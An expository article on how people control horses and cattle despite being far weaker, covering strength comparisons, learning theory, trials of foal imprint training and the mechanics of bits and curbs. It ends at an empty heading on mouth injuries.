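# How humans control horses and cattle despite being physically weaker

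## The difference in strength and the basic ways of training an animal

People keep horses and cattle for riding, farm work, milk and meat. They domesticated cattle roughly 10,000 years ago and horses later. *The role of associative and non-associative learning in the training of horses* (Baragli, Padalino and Telatin, 2015) dates the domestication of horses to 6,000 years ago, though research on ancient DNA points to a little over 4,000 years ago for the ancestors of today's horses. An adult horse or cow is strong enough to drag or trample its handler, but usually does neither. Understanding why is useful to farmers, riders and vets. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because people may have to control systems more capable than they are.

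### Weight, pull and kick

The average adult weighs 62 kilograms worldwide and about 81 in North America, according to *The weight of nations*. Ordinary riding and trotting horses weigh about 500 to 660 kilograms. *Are the recommended proportions of mature body weight being achieved*, a study of Brazilian dairy herds, modelled the mature weight of Holstein cows at 705 kilograms and of Jerseys at 460. *Longitudinal characterization of mature beef bull seminal fluid and blood serum metabolome* (Williams, Crouse and colleagues, 2026) reported the weight Angus bulls lost over a breeding season in kilograms and as a percentage, and these figures imply starting weights of about 960 to 1,115 kilograms. A Jersey cow is therefore about seven times as heavy as the average person worldwide, a Holstein about eleven times, and an Angus bull at least fifteen times.

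Horses and cattle can pull harder all day than a person can in a single effort. Standing and pulling on a handle, men reach about 400 newtons at best and women about 240 (10 newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram). Inns's *Matching tillage implements to draught animal potential* gives the working rule that cattle can sustain a pull of 10 to 12 percent of their body weight and horses 12 to 14 percent. For a 700-kilogram ox or a 600-kilogram horse, that is roughly 700 to 800 newtons, nearly double a man's best single effort. By the same rule, a one-tonne bull could sustain 1,000 newtons or more.

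Peak pulls took longer to measure because the force needed to start a wagon depends on the ground under it. *Early Dynamometer Measured Horses' Pulling Power* (Moore, 2010) describes how E.V. Collins of Iowa State College solved this problem in the 1920s with a vehicle whose wheels stayed locked until the team had lifted a known weight. On one such machine, Time reported, two Percherons weighing 1,725 and 1,905 pounds pulled 2,300 pounds, or about 5,100 newtons each. By 1943 the record for heavy pairs was 4,100 pounds, according to Small Farmer's Journal's *Collar Hames and Harness Fitting*. Each horse's share of that is more than twenty times a man's maximum. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who pull with their hands in these tests while the horse leans into a collar, but a collar would not make up a twentyfold difference.

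Kicks are briefer and more dangerous. *Kick loads from horses* (Ventorp and von Wachenfelt, 2014) reports 472 impacts on plywood mounted on force sensors in the boxes of 16 horses. Nine in ten were below 1,924 newtons. The hardest reached about 8,700, but the paper suggests that horses can probably kick harder and cites a German report of 19,000. It puts the energy of one kick at about 350 joules, roughly what it takes to drive a hoof through a standard steel-tube stable grille. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Safe cattle handling* warns that cattle are heavy and surprisingly fast, and tells farmers never to get into a race (a narrow walled passage) with large ones.

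### What both animals are like

Horses and cattle are prey animals, and they usually run from danger. They fight when they feel trapped, or over young and food. They rely on their group for safety, so a horse has to learn to leave its companions and carry a rider down a road. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Training Horses Safely* adds that a horse may treat something new, or a familiar object in an odd place, as a danger.

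Horses and cattle have eyes on the sides of their heads, so they can see almost everything around them. A horse has blind areas directly in front and directly behind, so Oklahoma State University Extension advises approaching at the shoulder. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (2022) likewise tells farmers not to step suddenly into a cow's blind spot, and not to beat or shout at cattle unnecessarily, since cattle "remember bad experiences". Horses also have good memories, but their other mental abilities are less settled. Oklahoma State says they have no appreciable reasoning ability, while Baragli and colleagues stress that they recognise individual people and horses and manage fairly complicated social relations.

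### How they learn

The research on training is mostly about horses, but the rules of learning are the same in other domestic mammals.

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that recurs and turns out to be harmless. *The application of learning theory in horse training* (McLean and Christensen, 2017) distinguishes it from tired muscles or dulled senses. The horse can still feel the saddle and could still buck, but it no longer reacts. Young horses habituate to the saddle, to a person's weight and, often with the most difficulty, to the steady squeeze of the girth, the strap that holds the saddle on. The effect is specific, so a horse that ignores flags may still bolt from a motorbike. Repeated exposure can also make a response stronger, which psychologists call sensitisation. For example, after a dog has burst out of a bush, a horse may shy at smaller and smaller rustles.

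Trainers therefore use systematic desensitisation, in which they introduce a frightening stimulus at a low intensity, reward the horse for staying calm, and increase the intensity only once the horse reliably ignores the current level. Police horses often learn to tolerate smoke, flags and advancing crowds this way. One variant uses the horse's curiosity. A horse that has backed away from a strange object usually stares at it for a while and then comes to investigate, so a rider can let the horse follow a tractor that is driving away, stop the horse before it takes fright, and then let it catch up again.

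In flooding, the handler skips the small steps, restrains the horse and exposes it to the thing it fears at full intensity until it stops reacting. If the handler gives up while the horse is still struggling, the horse learns that struggling works. Even when the handler persists until the horse is quiet, the quiet may be learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape because nothing it does has any effect.

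In classical conditioning, an animal that repeatedly meets a neutral signal just before something that matters to it, such as food or pain, comes to respond to the signal alone. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to count, had learned that slight, unintended changes in people's posture came before food. In the same way, some horses that have had injections start to fight when they see the vet.

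In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. Reinforcement makes a behaviour more likely and punishment makes it less likely. "Positive" means that the trainer adds something, and "negative" means that the trainer takes something away. Giving a horse food for walking into a trailer is positive reinforcement, and slackening the rein when it slows down is negative reinforcement. Smacking a horse for biting is positive punishment, and holding back feed when it paws the ground is negative punishment. People so often read the labels as "good" and "bad" that McLean and Christensen want to replace them with "addition" and "subtraction".

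Most horse training relies on negative reinforcement, which requires an aversive, meaning anything an animal will work to escape or avoid, whether or not it hurts. Horses treat each other in much the same way. One makes a mild threat and escalates it until the other moves away. They also do this to people. When a horse swings its foot away and the farrier steps back, the horse learns that swinging its foot makes the farrier move away.

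### From firm pressure to a light touch

Baragli and colleagues describe how a rider teaches a horse to step sideways, away from the leg. The rider presses with one leg and resists with the reins, so that going forward doesn't relieve the pressure. The horse first pushes forward, which has worked before, and may also shake its head or try to bite the rider's leg, but the rider keeps pressing. Eventually the horse shifts slightly sideways, and the rider immediately releases the pressure. With repetition, the horse shifts sideways sooner, until that is the first thing it tries. The rider can then keep pressing until the horse takes a full step, and later several steps. Trainers call this gradual increase in what the horse must do shaping.

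After that, the rider begins each request with a light touch and uses firm pressure only if the horse doesn't respond. Because the touch always comes first, it predicts the firm pressure, and by classical conditioning a 600-kilogram horse starts to move at the touch alone, which is far too light to push it. A change in the rider's seat, or a word, can replace the touch in the same way.

Horses learn from the release of pressure. Pressure motivates a horse to act but doesn't show it what to do, and the horse tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the pressure stopped. Baragli and colleagues give the example of a horse that rears. The rider clings to its neck to stay on, the reins go slack, and the horse learns that rearing slackens the reins. Releasing too late is also a mistake, because a rider who keeps the leg on after the sideways step in effect punishes the right answer, and the horse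 goes back to guessing. The handler has a few seconds at most to release the pressure, and sooner is better. Good riders may be timing their signals more precisely than that, since McLean and Christensen cite work which implies that a horse can respond to a signal only while the leg it is being asked to move is off the ground.

More force does not make up for bad timing. Sudden or severe pressure makes defensive behaviour more likely, so a badly timed release is more likely to reward it. Such pressure also raises arousal, which helps a horse learn in small amounts but interferes with learning when it is high, especially if the task is hard. If the pressure never stops, the horse habituates to it, and the rider complains of a "heavy mouth" and pulls harder. Very little force is needed if the release is well timed. Some horses have learned to jump about during injections because the needle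 once slipped out when they did. To correct this, Baragli and colleagues suggest tapping the neck with a finger, continuing while the horse moves, and stopping the moment it stands still.

Strength still matters in an emergency. McLean and Christensen warn that a frightened horse may ignore a voice command it learned through food rewards, whereas a rider can increase the pressure on a rein until the horse responds.

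### Three explanations of human control

Learning theory explains how a horse learns to move in response to a touch, but not why people can control an animal stronger than they are. The three candidate explanations overlap, since a rein is a tool, it works through discomfort, and someone had to invent it. They still lead to different predictions for cases where the tool, the discomfort or the human ingenuity is missing.

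The obvious explanation is that humans are more intelligent. McLean and Christensen point to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which is much larger and more complex in humans and lets them replay past events and imagine future ones. A person can plan next week's lesson or build a fence before the animal tries to leave. If intelligence explains control, a bright person with no experience or equipment should manage fairly well. Cleverer animals should also be harder to control than duller ones of the same size, and control should fail mainly when the animal outwits the handler.

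Another explanation is the animal's motivation. The horse could leave, but the handler has made giving way the easiest route to comfort, company or food. McLean and Christensen call horse training "largely dependent on motivation". Tillers International (2025), a Michigan organisation that works with draught animals, notes that oxen often given loads they cannot move may refuse to pull their best, though they are as strong as before. If this explanation is right, a child should be able to control a willing horse, but nobody, however clever, should be able to steer one in full panic. Control should fail abruptly, because it fails when a stronger motive displaces the trained one. An animal that never learned to accept people should be almost unmanageable without walls.

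The remaining explanation is collective technology: tools, facilities and knowledge that many people have built up, often without knowing why they worked. Horse training is thousands of years older than the science that explains it. Inns likewise describes harness and ploughs as the product of long observation and trial, and dates the first recorded animal-drawn implements to more than 4,000 years ago. In the theory that came later, a plough's draught, H, equals the net downward force on it, V, divided by the tangent of the angle of pull (H = V / tan α), so a steeper pull reduces the draught. When Inns put a strap over a donkey's hips and raised the angle from about 20 to 35 degrees, the draught fell from about 70 kilograms-force to 48. The equation supports farmers' long-standing complaint that their ploughs were too heavy, which many manufacturers had rejected.

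Modern equipment can reverse the difference in strength. In *Forces Exerted by Hydraulic Cattle Chutes*, Perino, Parker and colleagues found that peak forces in the powered steel stalls that hold cattle for treatment could exceed 3,000 pounds, or 13,000 newtons. If control depends on inherited equipment and know-how, an ordinary person with a good yard should do better than a brilliant person in an open field. Control should also have improved over the centuries even though human brains did not, and it should collapse when people lose the equipment or the know-how.

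## Handling newborn foals and calves

A newborn foal of an ordinary riding breed weighs about 50 kilograms, so a person can hold it down, but it soon grows too strong for this. Pereira-Figueiredo, Rosa and Sancho Sanchez (2024), in *Forced Handling Decreases Emotionality but Does Not Improve Young Horses’ Responses*, recorded weights of roughly 130 to 150 kilograms in eight-month-old Lusitano foals. Some breeders therefore try to teach a horse to obey on its first day of life. If this works, the adult horse yields to people because it learned to do so while they were stronger and never discovered that it had become the stronger one.

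### Miller's imprint training

Robert Miller, a Californian vet, noticed in the 1960s that foals he had helped deliver and towelled dry were less afraid of him when he returned about three weeks later to vaccinate them. He developed a method from this and published it in 1991 as *Imprint Training of the Newborn Foal*.

The Horse's *Imprinting Foals* describes Miller's procedure. One person holds the mare nose to nose with the foal so she can sniff and lick it. Miller kneels with the foal's back against his knees, ideally before it has stood up, and bends its head back so it can't rise. He dries it and rubs its head and ears, then wiggles a finger in each nostril and rubs its gums and tongue. He works along the neck and back to the tail, bends and straightens each leg until it goes limp, and taps the soles of the feet. He also puts a gloved finger in the anus to prepare the foal for thermometers.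 Then he rolls it over and does the other side. He rubs it with newspaper and plastic, runs electric clippers against its face and legs, sprays it with warm water and dries it with a hair dryer. The session takes about an hour. The University of Georgia's *The New Foal Year 1* (2022) still recommends the method and includes Miller's advice to repeat each activity 30 to 100 times.

Miller continues with each stimulus until the foal relaxes. The rule about releasing pressure applies here too, since a foal that jerked its head and had its ear released would learn to jerk its head. He warns that mistakes with a bold, flighty foal can "create a monster". On the following days he repeats anything the foal still fears and teaches it to lead.

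Miller believes that the foal bonds with the handler much as it does with its mother, that being held down teaches it to submit to people for life, and that its good attitude lasts a lifetime unless someone spoils it. In *Half a Century of Imprint Training*, he calls the method "100% effective" if done correctly. He points to his own horses and to a Colorado guest ranch whose horses are exceptionally calm. But neither example can show what the first hour achieved, because the ranch also lets guests' children play with groups of foals, and Miller's own foals had three or four hours of lessons over two weeks and then lived with an expert.

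### Why this isn't true imprinting

The name "imprint training" comes from the work of the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who studied newly hatched geese. A gosling attaches itself to the first moving thing it sees, normally its mother, and follows it. Miller thinks foals do the same on their first day, and reports that one bonded with a tractor and another with a manure cart.

In the Swedish research review *Tidig hanteringsträning (”imprinting”) av föl*, Karlsson (2018) gives reasons to reject the comparison with imprinting. An imprint-trained foal doesn't follow the person in preference to the mare, and as an adult it doesn't direct sexual behaviour at people. Foals do bond just after birth, but with the mare, through licking, touch and calls.

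Miller's handling of the foal is closer to habituation by flooding than to imprinting, and he uses the words "habituation" and "flooding" himself. The difference matters for his claim that the effects last a lifetime, because imprinting is hard to reverse, while an animal that has habituated to something often starts reacting again after a long break. If foals imprint on people, a single session at birth should still have a visible effect months later, and a session on the third day should have much less effect.

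### What the trials found

Jennifer Williams and colleagues at Texas A&M University tested both predictions in *Effects of imprint training procedure at birth on the reactions of foals* (2003). They divided 131 foals into groups that had no training, four sessions (at birth and after 12, 24 and 48 hours), or a single session at birth or 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours later. People then left the foals largely alone until they were six months old. The researchers measured how long it took to complete six tests and how much the foals' heart rates changed during ten. Four of these 16 measures differed significantly between groups, more than chance would usually produce, but the differences followed no pattern. Neither the number of sessions nor their timing made the foals calmer or better behaved.

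Williams, Friend and colleagues (2002) had already tested younger foals, at one, two and three months, in *The effects of early training sessions on the reactions of foals*. According to Karlsson, they too found no significant differences, for example in how long it took to catch the foals.

Miller's supporters can object to how the Texas team trained the foals. The Horse's *Effects of Imprinting* reports that the foals belonged to the state prison system, that four of the five trainers were prison staff, and that their skill varied. The trainers also followed Miller's method only approximately, and an expert might have done better. However, the study began with questions from ranchers who wanted gentler foals, and results from ordinary handlers are more useful to them.

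Two smaller trials had more favourable results. *Outcome of tactile conditioning of neonates, or "imprint training"* (Spier, Berger Pusterla and colleagues, 2004) compared 19 foals trained at birth and again a day later with 21 untrained foals. Of the 40, 28 completed the study. At three months, the trained foals resisted less when people touched their legs or picked up their hind feet. Most foals in both groups accepted vaccines, worming paste and blood sampling with little or no resistance, so there was little for training to improve in those procedures.

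Simpson (2002), as summarised by Kane in *Research Journal*, trained some of 15 foals at birth and daily for five days. At four months, an observer who didn't know which foals had been trained rated the trained ones calmer and friendlier, and they were easier to put in stocks and to take blood from. They were no better about having their ears rubbed or their feet tapped, although the training had included both. Spier's foals, by contrast, had improved at a specific thing they had practised. With so few animals, some of these differences may be due to chance.

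*Effects of neonatal handling on subsequent manageability, reactivity and learning ability* (Lansade, Bertrand and Bouissou, 2005) compared 13 Welsh foals handled every day for their first 14 days with 13 unhandled foals. Handling consisted of fitting a halter, patting the foals all over, lifting their feet and leading them 40 metres. Two days after the last session, the handled foals did better on all four measures of manageability. They did better on two after three months and on one after six months, and after a year the groups were the same. The handled foals were never less fearful of isolation, strange objects or surprises, and at 14 months they learned no faster.

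Miller's first observation fits this pattern, since he saw his foals again at three weeks. *The effect of early handling of foals on their reaction to handling* (Søndergaard and Jago, 2010) also reports a modest early benefit. Søndergaard and Jago handled 22 foals for ten minutes, three times a day, on the first two days, and left another 22 alone. At about two weeks, the handled foals reacted to freeze branding just as the others did, but at six weeks they let a stranger come closer before moving away.

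### Whether a still foal is a calm one

Miller counts a foal that has stopped resisting as relaxed. Henry, Richard-Yris and colleagues at the University of Rennes in France question this in *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development* (2009). They handled nine foals for about 70 minutes straight after birth and left ten undisturbed as controls. The nine tried to get up an average of about 11 times each and then lay still, but their muscles stayed tense. Seven breathed fast and five trembled. At six months, the handled foals spent 24 percent of their time within a metre of their mothers, against 11 percent for the controls. Only two of them played with other foals, against nine of the ten controls. The method is meant to create a bond with people, but when a stranger stood in the paddock, only three of the handled foals came to investigate, against nine of the controls.

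But Henry's team separated each foal from its mother during the session, whereas Miller keeps them in contact. The handled foals also first suckled about 48 minutes later than the others. Either the separation or the delay could have caused the harm. In an earlier comparison, Henry, Richard-Yris and Hausberger (2006) found that foals that people had only helped to the teat for their first feed tended to avoid an approaching person at two weeks and physical contact at one month (*Influence of various early human–foal interferences on subsequent human–foal relationship*).

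The longest follow-up, from the same laboratory, is *Locomotor Inhibition in Adult Horses Faced to Stressors* (Durier, Henry and colleagues, 2012), which compared nine handled foals with eight controls. Within ten minutes of birth, before each handled foal had stood or suckled, Henry held it down, stroked it all over and applied a towel, a plastic bag and a water spray, repeating each until the foal kept still. The sessions lasted 72 minutes on average. Afterwards all 17 grew up under the same conditions, and people did little more than feed them.

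At one year, each horse spent a minute and a half alone in a familiar stall, where the handled horses whinnied and moved around about as much as the controls. When the experimenter left a brightly coloured balloon in the stall, both groups took about the same time to approach it, but the controls moved around more actively. At two years, each horse spent ten minutes alone in an unfamiliar arena 18 metres across. The handled horses again whinnied as much as the controls, which suggests that the groups were equally distressed, but they did significantly less brisk walking, trotting and cantering (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred). The next day, in the same arena, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.07).

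Durier and colleagues suggest that the foals learned at birth that struggling was useless, a form of learned helplessness, and that this is why, as two-year-olds, they called for company but made less effort to find it. That's plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study had only 17 horses, several comparisons showed no difference, and nobody measured heart rate or stress hormones. The handled horses whinnied as much as the others, which counts against the idea that they were simply calmer. A handler who judged them by how much they moved would have thought they were calmer, which may be part of why imprint training has so many satisfied users.

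In dvm360's *Training newborn foals (Proceedings)*, Miller calls the charge of learned helplessness "completely false", arguing that helpless animals learn badly, while his foals learn eagerly and win competitions. Pereira-Figueiredo, Costa and Carro (2017) tested learning directly in *Behavioural changes induced by handling at different timeframes in Lusitano yearling horses*. They gave each foal three handling sessions, starting on the day of birth, at about 50 days or just after weaning, and later taught the foals to lead and trot in hand. The foals handled at birth reacted least to people and new situations, but they learned no better than those handled at 50 days and were more troublesome to train. Only the group handled at weaning passed every part of the final test.

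### Handling older foals

An older foal has already bonded with its mother, so handling it can't disturb the first feed. In a 2024 study, Pereira-Figueiredo and colleagues worked with 31 Lusitano foals at Portugal's national stud, starting when the foals were three months old. They handled 12 on three consecutive days and nine once a month for three months, and did not handle the other ten. In each session of about ten minutes, two people restrained the foal while it stood, put a halter on it, brushed it, and touched it, including inside its mouth and nostrils. Meanwhile, another handler brushed its mother nearby.

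At eight months, a month after weaning, the foals went one at a time into a stock, a stall one metre wide and two metres long. Both handled groups reacted less to isolation and restraint than the controls did. Reactions to a stranger touching and haltering them were scored from 0 (the foal kept its feet still) to 5 (the foal was a danger to itself and others). The foals handled daily averaged 0.95, compared with 2.08 for the controls. The handled foals were no easier than the controls to vaccinate, worm or take blood from.

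The next day each foal met a stranger in a small pen. No foal in any group went up to the person of its own accord. When the person walked towards them, the handled foals were less evasive, and those handled daily let the person touch more of their bodies. But they also showed less interest in the person, spending only 9.5 seconds out of three minutes watching, sniffing or approaching, compared with about 30 seconds for the controls.

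The daily-handled foals also had a higher ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell, at 2.55 against 1.46 in the controls. This ratio tends to rise under prolonged stress. The monthly group didn't differ significantly from the controls. Pereira-Figueiredo and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of poor welfare, but half an hour of careful handling seems a small cause for stress five months later. The foals were also confined in the stock when their blood was drawn, the difference was only just significant, and their other results were normal. Their lack of interest in people deserves more weight because Henry's foals showed it too, although Simpson's showed the opposite.

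Weaning looks like the best time to start. In *Effects of handling at weaning on manageability and reactivity of foals*, Lansade's group handled 16 Anglo-Arab foals for 12 days, some immediately after weaning and others three weeks later, and left another eight unhandled. The foals that started immediately were easier to halter and lead during the sessions. Ten months later, both handled groups were still easier to handle and less reactive than the unhandled foals, and a smaller difference remained after 18 months. Lansade found no benefit from handling at birth that lasted as long. A newly weaned foal has just lost its mother's company, which may make it more willing to accept a person's.

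### Letting the mare set the example

Henry's team had its best results without touching the foals. In *Human-mare relationships and behaviour of foals toward humans* (2005), an experimenter brushed and hand-fed 21 mares for a total of 75 minutes over their foals' first five days. Another 20 mares got no such attention. At about a month old, the first group's foals accepted a saddle pad more quickly than the others, and when they were over a year old, even a stranger could approach and stroke them sooner.

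These foals had also spent more time around people than the controls, so the mares' example may not fully explain their behavior. Still, in Henry's 2006 comparison, a person just standing still near young foals improved their later reactions only slightly, and forced stroking didn't improve them at all. The mare's calmness also seems to matter, since foals with calm mothers stayed closer to the handler during the brushing than foals with protective ones.

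The method works less reliably on older foals. In *Are 6-month-old foals sensitive to dam's influence?* (2007), the researchers tried it with 16 mares and their six-month-old foals. The foals' reactions to people improved on average but varied widely. *Early-life object exposure with a habituated mother reduces fear reactions in foals* (2015) showed that the method can also help with objects. The researchers first habituated 22 mares to five frightening situations. Half the mares then repeated them weekly with their foals beside them during the foals' first eight weeks. At five months, those foals had lower heart rates in fear tests and explored more than foals that had spent the same time in an empty arena.

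### Calves

Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers within a day or so and feed them by hand. Most beef calves stay with their mothers and may first meet people up close when they are branded, vaccinated and castrated. Miller says that such a first encounter makes range cattle skittish for life. He has heard that adult cattle are easy to approach on nine ranches where workers towel-dry the newborn calves, but he does not compare them with other herds.

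Handling seems to affect cattle most in the first days of life, at weaning and around a cow's first calving. Krohn and colleagues in Denmark found that dairy calves handled in their first four days were later more willing to approach people than calves handled when slightly older. They then found no such effect when the mother was present during the handling. In Henry's study, which seems to show the opposite, people brushed and fed the mares, whereas these cows watched a person handle their calves. Hemsworth and colleagues in Australia found that heifers (young cows) handled around their first calving flinched and kicked less in the milking parlour.

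Lürzel and colleagues in Vienna stroked dairy calves and talked to them quietly. Researchers often stroke the underside of the neck, because cattle lick each other there and seem to like it. The stroked calves let people come closer than other calves did. In a later experiment, the group stroked heifers, which became less afraid of people whether or not they had also been stroked as calves. Farmers who miss the first weeks can therefore still reduce their animals' fear later.

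### Animals with too little fear

Handlers also rely on an animal keeping its distance. A cow that is slightly wary of people moves off when someone walks towards her, and a horse that respects a person's space doesn't walk over them. Animals reared by hand often lose this wariness. A bottle-fed calf that butts its feeder for milk is a nuisance at 40 kilograms, but the same habit is a serious danger once the animal weighs 900 kilograms. Orphan foals may nip, rear and strike at people in play, as they would with another foal.

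In an experiment with Hereford bulls, Price and Wallach (1990) found that those hand-reared in isolation threatened people far more often than those hand-reared in groups. Both groups were used to people, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the threats. A bull that grew up without other cattle seems to treat people as rivals of its own species, and such bulls do attack handlers. This is closer to Lorenz's imprinting than anything in Miller's method is, and it makes the animal harder to control. Farmers can reduce the risk by rearing orphans in groups and castrating hand-reared bull calves.

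Imprint-trained foals may show a milder form of the problem. Karlsson reports that the foals handled at birth by Pereira-Figueiredo's team were disobedient and crowded their trainers. Miller agrees that some owners spoil their foals but blames poor technique.

### How long the benefit lasts

Handling foals at birth makes some of them easier to halter and lead, and their feet easier to pick up, for a few months. Handling at weaning can help for a year or more. None of these experiments followed horses into a working life under saddle, so none directly tests Miller's claim about lifetime effects. But the benefits Lansade measured had disappeared within a year, and at two years old, Durier's horses were less active when alone, which doesn't necessarily mean they were more willing to do what people ask.

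Repetition may help the benefit last. Karlsson describes a study in which people often cleaned foals' hooves during their first month, and those foals were still less wary after their first birthday. She also cites researchers who advise repeating early lessons regularly until a horse starts training under saddle.

The handler's skill probably matters too, though the newest evidence for this is weak. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Social Interactions and Foundational Training on Behavior*, paired 13 newly weaned foals at the University of Florida with student handlers for two-hour lessons twice a week over about three months. The lessons used light pressure and immediate release. Foals with the more skilled students became less fearful and stubborn, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell. But the study had no untrained group, and the foals might have settled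 down anyway after being weaned and moved. Judges also rated the students' skill at the end of the course, when having an easy foal would have made a student look more skilled.

The unhandled foals are also evidence against the idea that a horse obeys because a person once overpowered it. In Williams's trial, they behaved as well at six months as foals that had been handled in four sessions, and most of Spier's unhandled foals let a vet vaccinate them at three months with little or no fuss. People can therefore start handling a horse later, when it is already stronger than they are, and still make it manageable.

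## The bit, the bridle and the spur

Most riders control a horse through a bit, a bar that lies across its mouth and has a rein at each end. A bridle, a set of straps around the head, holds the bit in place. Like the nose ring and the twitch, the bit lets a person apply a small force to a sensitive part of a large animal.

A horse has a gap between the front teeth and the cheek teeth on each side of its lower jaw. The bit sits in these gaps, across the tongue. Riders call the gums there the bars. *Mouth Pain in Horses* (Mellor, 2020) describes the bars as a membrane over a narrow edge of bone, densely supplied with pain receptors. A pull on the reins presses the bit against the bars and the tongue, and draws back the corners of the lips, sometimes to twice their resting length.

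### Snaffle and curb

With a snaffle, the reins attach to rings at the ends of the mouthpiece, so the mouth receives only the pull of the reins. Many snaffles have one or two joints. *Factors Influencing the Intra-Oral Movement of the Bit* (Pollaris, Hannes and colleagues, 2025) summarises X-ray studies of jointed snaffles in which the joint tipped towards the front teeth and the bit sank into the tongue. The studies did not find the commonly assumed nutcracker effect, in which the bit closes on the jaw.

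A curb has a rigid mouthpiece with a metal arm, or shank, at each end. The reins attach to the bottom of the shanks, and a chain or strap runs from the top of one shank to the top of the other, behind the chin. This makes the curb a lever. Call the rein tension T, the length of shank below the mouthpiece b, and the length above it a. The rein pulls the bottom of the shank backward and the top tips forward, until the chain tightens against the chin and stops it. The turning effects about the mouthpiece then balance. The rein's is T × b and the chain's is C × a, where C is the force in the chain, so:

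C = T × b/a

The rein and the chain both pull the bit backward, and the jaw has to resist both. The force on the mouthpiece, M, is therefore:

M = T + C = T × (1 + b/a)

If the rider pulls with 20 newtons on a curb with 5 centimetres of shank above the mouthpiece and 10 below, the chain carries 40 newtons and the mouthpiece 60. With a snaffle, the same pull puts 20 newtons on the mouthpiece.

The lever squeezes the horse's jaw without pulling its head back any harder. When the rider applies 20 newtons, the mouthpiece pushes the jaw backward with 60 and the chain pushes it forward with 40. The net backward force is still 20 newtons, and the other 40 squeeze the jaw between the mouthpiece and the chain.

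A real curb only roughly follows these equations. *Comparison of Rein Forces and Pressure Beneath the Noseband and Headpiece* (MacKechnie-Guire, Clayton and colleagues, 2025) points out that its pivot moves and that the tightness of the chain changes how far the bit turns and where the force goes. But the curb seems to act mainly by pressing. Pollaris's team cut windows into the heads of five dead horses and watched the bits move as they pulled the reins. A pull of four kilograms on both reins moved the snaffles back by about 10 millimetres on average, and the curb by only 2.

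Experienced dressage riders often use a double bridle, which has a curb bit and a small snaffle called a bridoon, each with its own reins. MacKechnie-Guire and colleagues measured rein tension in 11 high-level dressage horses, ridden once in a snaffle bridle and once in a double bridle. Total tension was about the same in both at the walk and canter, but at the trot it averaged 48 newtons with the snaffle and 40 with the double bridle. According to *Regulatory Integrity and Welfare in Horse Sport* (2025), which Mellor co-wrote, the president of the Danish Equestrian Federation publicly cited this as evidence that the double bridle presses less than a snaffle.

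That doesn't follow, because the sensors sat between the reins and the bit, so they could not measure the lever's effect. At the canter, the curb reins carried about 19 newtons and the bridoon reins about 30. If the curbs had the proportions in the example above, the two mouthpieces together pressed with nearly 90 newtons, compared with about 54 for the snaffle. This is only an illustration, since nobody can yet reliably measure pressure inside a live horse's mouth.

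### How hard a bit presses

Mellor estimated the pressure of the bit on the gum from rein tensions that other researchers had recorded. He assumed a contact area of 0.387 square centimetres, about the size of a square with 6-millimetre sides. Peak tensions of 51 to 166 newtons, the weight of 5.2 to 16.9 kilograms, give pressures of roughly 13 to 44 kilograms per square centimetre. Average tensions of 9 to 59 newtons give about 2 to 15 kilograms per square centimetre. Mellor invites readers to press a pen against the gum below their own lower front teeth, and expects most of them to find that even low pressures hurt.

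The calculation assumes that the whole pull presses on one small patch of gum. In a live horse, the tongue usually cushions the bars and the lips take some of the load. Mellor describes this cushioning but doesn't adjust for it, and also cites another team's estimate that average bit pressures were mostly only about 1 kilogram per square centimetre. The true figures could be several times lower than Mellor's.

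Hard pulls probably still hurt. Even if the tongue and lips took three quarters of the load, peak pressure on the gums would be about 3 to 11 kilograms per square centimetre. MacKechnie-Guire and colleagues cite tests in which horses flinched from a probe over the jaw joint at 500 to 600 kilopascals, or about 5 to 6 kilograms per square centimetre, and the gums are likely to be more sensitive than the jaw joint. The tongue is also sensitive, so moving the load there spreads the discomfort without removing it.

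Many riders aim for a rein contact of about 4 newtons, the weight of 400 grams, which Pollaris and colleagues describe as the generally accepted ideal. Even skilled riders use far more. The riders in MacKechnie-Guire's study averaged about 28 newtons across both snaffle reins at the walk and 54 at the canter. Riders are also poor judges of how hard they are pulling.

Horses put much less tension on the reins when nobody is holding them. *Bit type exerts an influence on self-controlled rein tension in unridden horses* (Kau, Potz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of ten riderless horses on a treadmill. Short reins ran from the bit to a strap around the body, so each horse set the tension by how it carried its head. Peak tension averaged no more than about 9 newtons per rein at the walk and 10.5 at the trot, while studies of ridden horses have recorded 50 or more. The horses pulled harder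 against a double-jointed snaffle than against a slightly curved bar without joints, where the highest average peak at the trot was 6.9 newtons. They may have found the jointed bit more comfortable to lean on, but unfamiliarity may also explain the difference, since nine of the ten had never worn the unjointed bit.

### Why the bit doesn't work by force

A pull of 166 newtons is about 3 percent of the weight of a 500-kilogram horse. Such a horse could pull about four times as hard for hours, according to Inns's rule for draught animals. A rider can also only brace against the horse. Someone who leans back on the reins pushes forward on the stirrups with the same force, so the force of the pull cannot slow the horse, just as a passenger cannot slow a car by pushing on the dashboard.

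The bit must therefore work by giving the horse a reason to slow down or turn. The horse learns to yield to it by negative reinforcement. Kau and colleagues describe an experiment with young horses that had never worn a bit. By the third day, their tension on the reins had fallen to just over half its first-day level.

In *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* (2021), Eisersiö, Byström and colleagues show how little force it takes to make a trained horse step back. A handler stood beside each of 20 riding-school horses and gradually tightened the reins until the horse stepped back, then released them, usually within a second. Each horse did this eight times in a bitted bridle and eight times in a halter, a headpiece with no bit. In 18 percent of the 320 trials, the horse stepped back while the handler was still taking up the slack. The peak tension at that stage averaged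 about 9 newtons across both reins, less than the weight of a kilogram.

Rein tension was much higher when horses resisted. It typically peaked at about 35 newtons when a horse pushed its nose forward. Eisersiö and colleagues think these horses had learned to push because doing so had sometimes pulled the reins out of a rider's hands.

Bit pressure also affects horses emotionally. In *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses*, Fenner, Webb and colleagues (2017) trained 68 horses to respond to bit pressure and found that their heart rates rose when the handler applied it.

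### Injuries to the mouth

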